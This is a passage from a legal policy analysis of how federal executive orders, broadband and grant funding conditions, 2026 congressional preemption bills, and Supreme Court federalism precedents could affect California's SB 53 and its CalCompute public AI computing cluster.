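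CalCompute would fit on the second, favorable list, but the order does not specify whether a "law" is a whole act or a single section. If the department evaluated whole acts, it could not sensibly put SB 53 on both lists, because one act cannot both conflict with the policy and be consistent with it. If it evaluated sections, it could call the frontier developer rules onerous and say that the CalCompute section promotes innovation.

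The second approach would be more accurate. It would also give California some evidence that the federal government treated CalCompute as separable from SB 53's safety duties. A court might give that a little weight when deciding whether a future preemption statute covered all of SB 53.

A place on the favorable list would not protect California's funding. The order attaches no reward to that list and does not let a state offset an onerous law with a helpful one, so if California had one law on each list, it would be in the same position under section 5 as a state with only the onerous law.

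### Conflicting reports about the evaluation

The evaluation was due on March 11, 2026, and two sources report that the department published it on time. The Next Web (2026) reported on April 19 that the department had flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* specifically lists SB 53 among the laws the department called onerous.

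Better evidence contradicts the reports that the department published the evaluation. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the department had either not completed the evaluation or not announced it publicly. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that the department had "yet to publish" it. No official document has turned up to support the wiki's account. Both reports that the evaluation was published give the deadline as the publication date, so they may have mistaken a scheduled publication for an actual one.

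The June statement is the latest direct statement found, and the department may have published the evaluation since. For now, no reliable source supports the claim that the federal government has officially declared SB 53 onerous. The signed order does not make that finding either, because it singles out only Colorado's law.

California could keep enforcing SB 53 after an official listing unless a court or a federal statute stopped it. The listing would most directly affect broadband funding.

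### The broadband money

Section 5(a) concerns what remains of BEAD, the broadband fund that the Senate tried to link to a moratorium in 2025. The Trump administration changed the program to favor the cheapest technology instead of fiber, and about $21 billion was left after states planned their networks. Officials use the term "non-deployment funds" for money that states might spend on things other than building networks.

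The order directed the Commerce Department to issue a policy notice by March 11, 2026 declaring states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This penalty applies to the whole state, so a county library could lose its chance at a grant to teach people to use the internet because the Legislature had regulated frontier developers.

NTIA, which runs BEAD, has repeatedly put off the decision:

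- **March 6, 2026.** NTIA postponed its guidance on how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).
- **June 30.** NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer", as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported.
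- **September 3.** NTIA issued a notice that dealt only with a new round of network building. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) explains that later guidance would still have to specify which states lose access because of onerous AI laws.
- **September 30.** Six senators from both parties pressed for the missing guidance, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.
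- **November 6.** NTIA sent states lists of locations for the new building round, which began a nine-month process, according to Neenan (2026), in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*.

The guidance may therefore not arrive until well into 2027. NTIA wants a better estimate of the new building round's cost before it addresses other uses, a spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). In the same article, Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion, so the government would have less non-deployment money to withhold. The order's mandatory exclusion covers only non-deployment funds, so it does not require NTIA to exclude California from the new building round.

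California could lose far more than the $2.5 million that GovOps estimated for designing CalCompute. On August 31, the federal government offered the state $1.42 billion for its broadband networks, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California's original allocation was $1.86 billion, which leaves about $440 million, though the state may need some of that for administration or the new building round.

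But CalCompute probably could not have used much of this money. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that participants at NTIA's spring listening sessions discussed digital literacy, access to devices and affordability. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska also wants the money to pay for precision agriculture. The 2025 Senate text would have made AI infrastructure a permitted use, but Congress did not pass it. The main danger to CalCompute would be that California might replace the lost broadband grants with its own money and have less to spend on a cluster.

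Dayen's article also describes a funding condition that already applies to California. "Condition 50" in the BEAD grant terms requires a state that accepts its award to stop enforcing its broadband laws against internet providers that receive the money. For California, this would last 14 years and cover net neutrality rules, required low-income plans, and any broadband laws the state passes later. Dayen wrote before Governor Newsom's November 1 deadline to accept. Condition 50 does not concern AI and would not affect SB 53, but it shows that NTIA is willing to require a state to stop enforcing some of its own laws as a condition of a grant.

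### Grants for university computing

Section 5(b) could matter more to CalCompute because it extends beyond broadband. It requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice over who receives the money. Each agency must determine whether it may make those grants conditional on states not enacting AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

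Unlike the broadband penalty, this condition would not have to wait for the Commerce Department's list. Section 5(b) covers any AI law that conflicts with the policy, "including" laws that the department has listed or the Task Force has challenged, so an agency could decide for itself that SB 53 conflicts. But section 5(b) only directs agencies to find out whether they may impose the condition, not to impose it. The Constitution also limits the conditions they can attach.

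Several federal programs support computing at universities, in ways that would affect CalCompute differently:

- The National Science Foundation's Advanced Computing Systems and Services program pays universities to acquire and run large machines for researchers around the country. It funded Expanse and Voyager, two systems at the University of California's San Diego Supercomputer Center. This is the closest match for CalCompute, although a national program might want more control over who uses the machine than California would like.
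- The foundation's NAIRR pilot gives researchers access to computing that already exists. Losing it would hurt some of CalCompute's likely users and might increase demand for the cluster, but it would not take away construction money.
- The Department of Energy owns the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California manages under a contract. Section 5(b) refers to grants, so it does not obviously cover this arrangement.

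It is unknown whether any of these programs has added a condition about state AI laws. Coverage of section 5 has focused on broadband, and only the terms of a particular funding call or award could settle the question. The Associated Press found no indication by mid-June 2026, about six months after the order, that the White House had carried out its threat to withhold money under it. But an agency could have added a condition since then, or put one in a new funding call without refusing anyone a grant.

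A condition written for states might also not apply to a university. Section 5(b) describes an agreement that lasts while "it receives the discretionary funding", and "it" seems to mean the state. If so, the condition would cover a grant to GovOps but perhaps not one to the University of California, given the university's constitutional independence. An agency could reply that a public university is part of the state. Stanford would have a better argument for keeping its grants because it is private.

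### How the safety duties could cost CalCompute a grant

Suppose the National Science Foundation offers $10 million for a university AI cluster and adds the section 5(b) condition. The University of California applies on behalf of CalCompute. The foundation decides that SB 53's safety duties conflict with federal policy and asks California to promise not to enforce them during the five-year grant. The university cannot make that promise for the Attorney General, who enforces the duties. If the state refuses, CalCompute loses the grant even though nobody has objected to SB 53's CalCompute section.

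Only the first link in this chain, the order's instruction to agencies, is well documented.

| Link | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The order tells agencies to consider grant conditions | Documented in section 5(b) |
| Federal officials decide that the safety duties are onerous or conflict with the policy | The Next Web and AI Law Wiki report a finding against California laws, but no official text supports them |
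| An agency adds the condition to a grant for university computing | No documented example, though award terms need checking |
| The condition applies to the University of California | Unclear from the wording of section 5(b) |
| CalCompute would otherwise have won the grant | Hypothetical, since nobody has designed the cluster |

If California did face this choice, it could accept the condition and still continue with CalCompute. It would be promising not to *enforce* conflicting laws, and carrying out the CalCompute section involves no enforcement against anyone. But it would have to stop enforcing the safety duties for five years, in exchange for a grant that might cover only part of a cluster.

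Moving CalCompute into a separate statute would help protect it from a preemption law that treated SB 53 as a single unit, but not from a funding condition, which depends on whether California has the safety duties in any statute. An exception for compute laws would not help with a funding condition either, unless it also protected the state's eligibility for grants.

CalCompute currently has no federal grant to lose, and state funds or private donations could pay for it. When the consortium reports on possible funding sources, it could also tell legislators which federal grants might depend on how California regulates AI developers.

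## Preemption bills in Congress in 2026 and their treatment of state computing projects

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several plans to regulate AI developers federally and override some state AI laws. None had become law by early December. The plans whose preemption wording is best known are two House texts from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One is a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and the other is a narrower bill called the FRONTIER Act.

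Neither bill would likely override the CalCompute section, because both target laws that govern how developers build, test or report on AI models. The FRONTIER Act would be a bigger problem for GovOps's idea of testing advanced models on CalCompute and charging developers for the tests.

### Why a limit to developers' obligations matters most

A preemption law could spare CalCompute through an exception for laws that help AI deployment, for laws on compute, or for a state's own purchases and use of AI. It could also spare CalCompute by preempting only state laws that impose obligations on AI developers.

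To use any of the exceptions, California would have to show that CalCompute fits the wording. It might have to argue that academic research counts as deployment, that "infrastructure" includes a public cluster, or that a start-up renting state machines is part of the state's own use of AI. None of those questions comes up if the federal law preempts only obligations on developers, because the CalCompute section requires officials to appoint a consortium and deliver a report but requires nothing of developers.

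Exceptions can also narrow during negotiations. The December 2025 executive order directed White House advisers to exempt state laws on compute and data centers from preemption, but their March 2026 recommendation mentioned only zoning and the placement of AI infrastructure.

If preemption is limited to developers' obligations, CalCompute is protected only as long as the project imposes none. If the Legislature later attached testing or reporting rules to the cluster, California would need an exception.

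### Blackburn's March draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal from a compromise helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. It would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and add rules on children's safety, copyright and political bias. The draft is nearly 300 pages long, according to Roll Call (2026), and Blackburn had previewed the plan in December without legislative text.

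The summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), promises "one federal rulebook" but does not give the preemption clause. An article in the National Law Review, written before the March text came out, said the plan would preempt state laws on "frontier AI developers' management of catastrophic risk" and "largely" preempt those on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness), but leave generally applicable law in place. After the release, Biometric Update reported only that the draft would override "at least some" state AI laws.

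If the March draft kept the scope that the National Law Review described, it would cover SB 53's safety duties but not its CalCompute section. SB 53's own clause overriding local safety rules has a very similar scope, and neither clause would stop a government from planning or buying a computing cluster. But these accounts of the preemption clause are secondhand and do not establish which exceptions the March draft contains.

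The draft could also affect CalCompute through agreements that the Secretary of Energy would make with data center owners and operators to protect consumers from higher electricity rates and other harms. A "covered entity" that refused to sign would lose eligibility for federal incentives and assistance chosen by the Secretary. If that term included public universities, the University of California might have to sign such an agreement to get federal help with a CalCompute data center. This condition would be much easier to accept than the grant conditions in the 2025 executive order, because it concerns the data center's effect on its neighbors and would not require California to give up any AI law.

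Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) calls the draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed up to then. The text is still a discussion draft and has no legal effect.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4 to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and that its preemption provision had already brought Trahan significant pushback.

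The draft would create federal versions of many of SB 53's duties, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. In exchange, section 121 would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft defines "development" as acts "performed or directed by a developer" before a model's deployment, such as setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to deploy (both provisions quoted in Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

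Section 121 would bar states from establishing a law it covers, keeping it in effect or enforcing it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The 2025 House moratorium barred only enforcement, so California could argue that the CalCompute section contains nothing to enforce. That argument would not work against section 121.

California should not need the exception. A law regulates development if it controls how a developer carries out the acts that the draft defines as development. The CalCompute section would eventually give developers another place to train models without controlling how they train them.

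The word "specifically" also helps because, as Bullock explains, "specifically regulating" covers less than "relating to", which courts have often read broadly in other preemption laws. A plan for a public cluster probably relates to AI development, since people would develop models on the cluster, but the plan does not specifically regulate development.

Bullock warns that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice as well as how the state describes it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not stand and walk unaided. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because, although it applied to sales, in practice it regulated slaughterhouses.

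The same approach would still leave the CalCompute section in force, because supplying computing power does not require or prohibit anything. Bullock's examples of laws that the draft would almost certainly preempt include California's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, and Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Each of these laws regulates what developers may build or must disclose.

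Rules for using the cluster would be more exposed to preemption. Suppose a state law let a start-up train a model on CalCompute only if it ran certain safety tests before release. The tests would be part of "development" under the draft's definition, and might be preempted even if California called them terms of use. California could answer that the start-up is free to rent machines elsewhere, whereas a slaughterhouse could escape the meat ban only by giving up sales in California. The difference is real, but the draft does not settle whether it would be enough to avoid preemption.

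The draft's exceptions would not help CalCompute much. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists exceptions for laws of general applicability, common law remedies and laws regulating the use or deployment of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum adds state powers granted by the draft itself. A researcher who runs an existing model on CalCompute is using AI, but one who trains a new model is developing it, so the exception for use would cover only part of the project. Neither account lists an exception for compute or for laws that facilitate AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the draft with the 2025 moratorium, which exempted laws that facilitate AI.

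CalCompute's protection under this draft therefore depends almost entirely on the main clause. An opponent might argue that SB 53 is a single law that specifically regulates development, so CalCompute would be preempted along with the safety duties. SB 53's severability clause and its division among three legal codes weaken that argument, as they did under the 2025 moratorium. Even if a court accepted the argument, the preemption would last only three years.

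Bullock considers the draft's effect on state laws that would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 more important than its effect on existing ones. That timing could still be awkward for CalCompute. If the Legislature funds the project's design soon, it would probably decide in those years whether to build the cluster and on what terms.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act but covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it the day it was introduced.

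Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law, regulation, order or other requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in these areas:

- **Transparency.** Disclosures about a developer's safety policies, its tests for catastrophic risk, or the features of a model that bear on such risk.
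- **Outside review.** Audits, evaluations and certifications by anyone other than the developer that relate to catastrophic risk, including requirements to give reviewers access to a model.
- **Incident reporting.** Reports to government bodies about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

The CalCompute section is outside this clause because it imposes no obligation on developers and its subject is not on the list. The words "or other requirement" also suggest that a court should look at each requirement separately, which makes it harder to argue that CalCompute must be preempted if the rest of SB 53 is.

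The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model for their own or others' use, unless they only deploy it. The University of California would therefore be a developer whenever its researchers trained a model. That does not bring the CalCompute section under section 9(b), because CalCompute's requirements for the cluster concern ownership and staff rather than catastrophic risk.

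The bill's effect on SB 53's safety duties is less clear. "New" could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, in which case SB 53 might survive. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal law. The sponsors want a single national standard instead of differing state rules, which favors the second meaning. CalCompute would be safe under either meaning.

Section 9(c) adds several exceptions, and the fourth is the most useful to CalCompute. It would still let states make rules "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". Like the similar exceptions in the executive order and the White House recommendation, this one fits a cluster for public universities better than one for private start-ups. The bill has no exception for facilitating AI or for compute, but CalCompute would not need one.

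The procurement exception protects procurement laws that impose obligations on developers, such as a law barring a state from buying a model unless its developer has passed an outside audit. An opponent could argue that the exception implies that section 9(b) would otherwise cover state projects, but the exception would serve a purpose even if section 9(b) covered only laws that impose obligations on developers.

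The preemption would be permanent because section 9 has no expiry date. It is otherwise much narrower than the June draft's and close to Bullock's earlier recommendation to preempt state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports only where federal rules replaced them.

#### What the bill would mean for a working cluster

Section 9(b) could preempt some ordinary rules for a shared computing center. One example is a state law requiring every company that trains AI on CalCompute to tell GovOps if someone steals its model. The bill's incident-reporting area expressly includes the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. This area is not limited to the most advanced models, because the bill refers to "an AI model". California could reduce the risk by requiring all users, including those simulating the weather, to report security breaches, because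 the first exception in section 9(c) protects generally applicable rules that do not target AI developers.

GovOps's November plan for safety testing on CalCompute, funded by a surcharge on developers' fees for outside reviews, would face more serious problems. The testing could go ahead if developers volunteered or if researchers used models that were already public. But a state law forcing developers to hand over models for catastrophic risk testing would almost certainly be preempted, because the outside-review area expressly includes requirements to provide access to models, weights and training data. The state procurement exception would help only if the state was testing models for its own use.

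The surcharge is harder to judge. A developer could argue that a charge on audits is an obligation "with respect to" outside review. California could reply that section 9(b) targets rules on what auditors examine and what developers must show them, and that a charge is not a "substantive" obligation of that kind. Both positions are plausible, and the answer might depend on whether developers were required to buy the reviews.

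Even a lawful surcharge might raise little money. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal licensing system for verification organizations, and the largest developers would use federally licensed reviewers. If those reviews replaced the ones California had planned to charge for, the state would have fewer fees to add a surcharge to. A legislature that expected the bill to pass would have good reason to fund CalCompute from the general budget or donations instead.

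The bill could also interrupt particular projects on the cluster. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew about the order and took part in the suspended work. If a company was training such a model on CalCompute, the cluster's operator might have to stop the job or face penalties of up to $10 million a day. Few academic clusters are likely to host frontier training runs, and the order would not stop CalCompute's other work.

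Section 9 does not make a state's federal grants depend on its AI laws, and Trahan's summary of the June draft lists no such condition. The FRONTIER Act could even reduce the financial risk that the executive order created for California. If the state could no longer enforce SB 53's safety duties, federal agencies would have less reason to withhold grants because of them. However, the order's funding provisions would remain in force unless the president or Congress withdrew them, and agencies might object to other California laws.

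### A national computing resource alongside state clusters

Two of the 2026 texts, Blackburn's draft and the Great American AI Act, would also expand public access to compute at the federal level. Both would establish in law the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is now a National Science Foundation pilot.

The two versions differ in who could use NAIRR and where its computers would come from:

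| | Blackburn's draft | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Students, researchers, non-profits, small businesses and academic institutions | Researchers, institutions, government entities and small private sector entities |
| Source of computing power | Donations from federal agencies and the private sector | NAIRR would "procure and provide" resources |
| Operator | An independent body chosen through bidding | Not specified in the summary |

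Nothing in either sponsor's summary would stop a state from building its own cluster. NAIRR would offer computer time, and a California researcher could use it alongside CalCompute, as many researchers already combine campus machines with national ones.

The Great American AI Act would probably be more useful to California than Blackburn's version. Since government entities could use NAIRR, GovOps or a public university might qualify directly. If "procure" includes buying computing time from public institutions, NAIRR might also become a customer of CalCompute. Blackburn's version would rely on donations from federal agencies and private companies, and her summary does not mention state-owned machines as a source.

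The Great American AI Act includes other research programs that might help. One would bring national laboratories, NAIRR and other public and private bodies together to test AI systems, which is close to what GovOps wants CalCompute to do. Another would fund AI research capacity at universities outside the top 100 for federal research spending. That would help California's smaller universities more than the University of California's largest campuses.

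A national resource could weaken the political case for CalCompute without affecting its legal position. CalCompute and NAIRR would have many of the same users, and legislators might ask why California should pay for machines that the federal government was already providing. The answer would depend on how much computing time NAIRR could offer and how long researchers had to wait for it. Supporters of CalCompute could also point out that a donated resource depends on its donors, while California would own its cluster and choose the users.

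For now, this competition is hypothetical. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan did formally introduce, leaves NAIRR out.

### Proposals without settled wording

A preemption clause can cover much more than the federal rules that come with it. The Great American AI Act would put its main safety duties on frontier developers but preempt state laws on the development of any AI model. So even a detailed press account of a proposal's safety rules may be little help in judging the proposal's effect on CalCompute.

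Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks. According to that account, the bill would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The senators had not yet published any text, so there is no wording to apply to CalCompute. Cruz had said that the Commerce Committee might hold a session to amend and vote on legislation, after canceling one planned before the August recess.

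In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its effect on CalCompute can't be judged until the new version is available. A company's proposal also has no formal status until a member of Congress introduces it.

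On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Press accounts described this plan and another House plan from the same month as preserving stronger state laws. Such a law would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, so even SB 53's safety duties might survive. It would be surprising if such a law overrode a public computing project, but the November 19 plan is only an outline, and its sponsors may still add exceptions or conditions.

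Senator Maria Cantwell also had a framework for frontier AI by October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This argument supports preempting conflicting duties on developers, but it does not apply to CalCompute, because companies have no extra rules to follow when California buys computers.

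Some members of Congress want to protect state laws instead. House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act in March to ensure that states could keep enacting AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update.

### The 2026 texts compared

| Text and status | State laws displaced | Exception most relevant to CalCompute | Result for the CalCompute section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft (March), discussion draft | Laws on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, according to an account of the earlier plan | Generally applicable law, according to the same account | Not covered if the March text kept this scope |
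| Great American AI Act (June), discussion draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on AI use or deployment, which fit only part of CalCompute | Very probably not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July), in House committee | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk policy | State procurement or use of AI | Not covered |
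| Senate negotiators' draft (September), no text published when reported | State AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | No conclusion possible |
| Anthropic's bill (October), a company proposal | Some state laws, in wording due to be rewritten | Unsettled | No conclusion possible |
| Two House plans (November), not enacted | Reportedly not stronger state laws | Unsettled | Probably safe if the final bills match the reports |

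## What court precedents say about overriding a state's own computing project

The federal texts proposed so far probably would not override the CalCompute section, but Congress could write one that names state computing clusters. No leading Supreme Court case involves such a cluster. The closest ones are about city phone service, sports betting, driver's licence records and cement.

These cases suggest that Congress would have to make its intention to override CalCompute very clear, and that a ban aimed only at states would probably be unconstitutional. Congress would have more freedom to regulate all large clusters, public and private, or to attach conditions to federal money.

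### Nixon and the clear-statement rule

The closest case is *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Missouri had forbidden its cities to offer telecommunications services. A federal statute barred state laws that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting the ability of any entity" to offer those services, so a group of Missouri cities asked the FCC to override the ban. The FCC refused, though it disliked Missouri's policy, and the Supreme Court agreed with the FCC.

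One practical reason the Court gave was that even if federal law removed the ban, a city would still have only the powers its state had given it. As the Court put it, "freedom is not authority". Cities could therefore have opened phone companies in some states but not in others.

The other reason was the clear-statement rule. Cities are agencies of their state, so a court will not read a federal law as coming between a state and its cities unless Congress has plainly said so. The phrase "any entity" was not plain enough, because it could mean private companies alone or include public bodies. Courts must read such a law "in a way that preserves a State's chosen disposition of its own power". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that passage in a later decision on city broadband, *State of North Carolina v. FCC* (2016).

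The CalCompute section governs how California uses its own power. It directs one state agency to house a consortium and gives preference to the state university as the cluster's host. The 2025 House moratorium covered state laws "otherwise regulating" AI, a phrase at least as unclear about a state's own projects as "any entity" was about cities in *Nixon*. A court that followed *Nixon* would therefore leave CalCompute outside the moratorium.

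This argument is stronger than one based on the general presumption against preemption, because lawyers dispute whether that presumption applies when a federal statute expressly preempts state law. *Nixon* involved an express preemption clause, and the Court still required a clear statement. The Sixth Circuit also treated the two rules as separate, so California could lose on the presumption and still rely on *Nixon*.

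The analogy has a serious weakness because Missouri was restricting public provision, while California would be providing a public service. Missouri's cities wanted federal help to escape the restriction, but California and its university may have no disagreement for federal law to resolve. An opponent could argue that *Nixon* protects a state's control over its subdivisions and has little to do with a state that provides computing itself.

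California could answer that a federal law that controls what a state's own agencies may do is at least as intrusive as one that frees a city from state control. In *Nixon*, the Court was concerned about interference with "the States' arrangements for conducting their own governments", and choosing which public body will plan and run a computing cluster is one of those arrangements. This seems the better reading of *Nixon*, but the Court has not applied the case to a state project of this kind.

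The analogy to Missouri is closest for the requirement that CalCompute be "fully owned and hosted". Suppose a cloud company persuaded a federal agency that this requirement was a barrier to AI deployment because it stopped the university from renting capacity. California, like Missouri, would have made a choice for a public body, and the federal government would be trying to let that body choose for itself. Even if the agency succeeded, the university would still need the state's authority and money to rent capacity.

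### City broadband in Tennessee and North Carolina

The Sixth Circuit considered how far *Nixon* extends in *Tennessee v. FCC*. Chattanooga's public electric company ran a fast fiber network, but Tennessee law confined it to the company's existing service area. Wilson, North Carolina, had a similar network. If Wilson expanded beyond its borders, it would lose its exemption from a 2011 state law that restricted where city networks could operate, how they set prices and how they were financed.

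In 2015 the FCC overrode most of these restrictions under a statute directing it to speed up broadband deployment by removing "barriers to infrastructure investment" and promoting competition. It had evidence that public networks did both. For example, Comcast had been raising its prices in Chattanooga for years, but cut them after the city's network arrived.

The court reversed the FCC in August 2016. It held that a general instruction to remove barriers was not a clear statement that the FCC could reassign decisions from states to cities, though it did not question the benefits of city broadband. The FCC had argued that *Nixon* concerned a total ban, while these states allowed city networks and only regulated them. The court thought it would be odd if a state could ban city networks but could not allow them with limits.

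Under this precedent, a federal agency could not override CalCompute by citing a general duty to promote AI or remove obstacles to it. The agency would need a statute that plainly covered state projects.

The decision also weakens an objection based on the University of California's independence. Chattanooga's electric company argued that the city's home-rule status, which limits the Tennessee legislature's power over it, loosened its tie to the state. The court found the point "hardly relevant", because nobody disputed that Tennessee's restriction was valid under the state's own constitution. The university's constitutional independence should likewise matter little to a federal preemption claim, provided California has followed its own constitution.

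However, the court called its holding "a limited one". No federal rule required the networks to expand, so the FCC was only changing who would decide whether they did. The court did not settle whether the clear-statement rule would apply if a state ordered a public body to break a valid federal rule. If Congress set a security standard for all large clusters and California told its university to ignore it, *Tennessee v. FCC* would give California little help.

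Judge Helene White, who dissented in part, would also have limited the clear-statement rule to a state's historic powers over its own government. She agreed that it protected the geographic limits and the local election requirement, but not North Carolina's requirement that cities include a private company's costs when setting prices, which she considered purely commercial. On this view, the rule would protect the appointment of CalCompute's consortium well, but not the hourly price of using its chips. A law journal comment, *Broad-banned*, also argues that the court should have read the rule more narrowly.

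The main limitation of the clear-statement rule is that Congress can satisfy it by drafting carefully. *A False Dawn for Federalism*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, argues that clear-statement rules are a poor substitute for real limits on federal power. A clause reading "no State may operate a public AI computing cluster" would be clear enough to satisfy the rule, so California would need a different defense.

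### A federal ban on state-run clusters

That defense would come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports gambling. In 2014, New Jersey repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. The Court held that the federal law violated the anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may not give direct orders to state governments.

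Earlier cases had applied this rule to federal laws that made states act, for instance by ordering local police to run background checks on gun buyers. The leagues argued that forbidding a state to act was different. The Court called that distinction "empty", since either way Congress would be controlling a state legislature.

The leagues also defended the law as ordinary preemption. The Court replied that a valid preemption provision must use a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. Many preemption clauses are worded as orders to states, but in substance they give private parties rights or impose duties on them. The clause that stops states from regulating airline prices, for example, gives airlines a federal right to set those prices. The gambling law gave no one a right to take bets and did not stop anyone from doing so.

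The hypothetical ban on state clusters probably meets the first requirement, because computing services are sold across state lines. It seems to fail the second, because companies that open clusters would have the same rights and duties as before, and only states would have to change their behavior.

The ban would be hard to defend as a right of commercial cloud companies to be free from subsidized public competition, even if Congress worded it that way. The Court in *Murphy* looked past the wording of preemption clauses to what they do, and a right not to face a state competitor is hard to distinguish from an order that states not compete. The ban would restrain only the state, unlike the airline clause, which protects what airlines themselves do.

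California's position is stronger still at the design stage. Congress would be forbidding a legislature to commission a report for its own use, and nobody in the private sector buys, sells or competes with that report. In *Murphy*, the Court compared the gambling law to placing federal officers in a state legislature with the power to stop votes. That comparison also fits a ban on planning a cluster well.

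*Murphy* may also affect how courts read the less explicit federal texts, because courts prefer a reasonable reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional problem. If a moratorium's words could either cover or omit the CalCompute section, covering it would turn a rule that protects AI companies into an order about a state's internal planning, which gives a court another reason to choose the narrower reading. This would not help SB 53's safety duties, because a federal law that overrode them would give developers a right to be free of them, as ordinary preemption does.

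*Murphy* did not decide whether Congress can forbid a state to run a business. The gambling law also barred states from operating sports lotteries, and the Court struck that part down only because it thought Congress would not have wanted it without the rest. The Court said that barring states from commercial activities open to private parties would be "unusual", and that it was "unclear what might justify such disparate treatment". Those words help California, but the Court was explaining what Congress probably wanted in 1992, not setting a constitutional limit. Justice Stephen Breyer joined all of the opinion except that part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*.

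Congress might also try to get around *Murphy* by forbidding companies to supply advanced chips to state-run clusters. This would restrict private conduct and stop CalCompute just as effectively. The gambling law in *Murphy* had a similar second clause, which barred private parties from running betting schemes under state law. The Court rejected that clause too, but only because it made no sense without the first. *Murphy* alone would therefore not be enough to strike down a ban on chip sales, though the ban would face other objections because its obvious aim would be to control the states.

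### Rules for every owner of a cluster

The best argument for federal power is that California would be acting as an owner of computers, and Congress may regulate owners. In the Supreme Court case *Reno v. Condon* (2000), South Carolina challenged a federal law restricting the release of personal information from driver's licence records. Many states were selling this information, and Wisconsin's transportation department earned about $8 million a year from it.

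The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It accepted that state employees would have to spend time learning and applying the rules, but found no commandeering because the law regulated states "as the owners of data bases" and did not require them to regulate their citizens. The Court relied on *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988), which had upheld federal restrictions on the type of bonds states could issue.

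If Congress may regulate states as owners of databases, it may also regulate them as owners of data centers, and so could regulate CalCompute. An opponent of the project would add that a ban on running a cluster, like the bond rule, regulates the state's own activity and doesn't tell California how to govern anyone.

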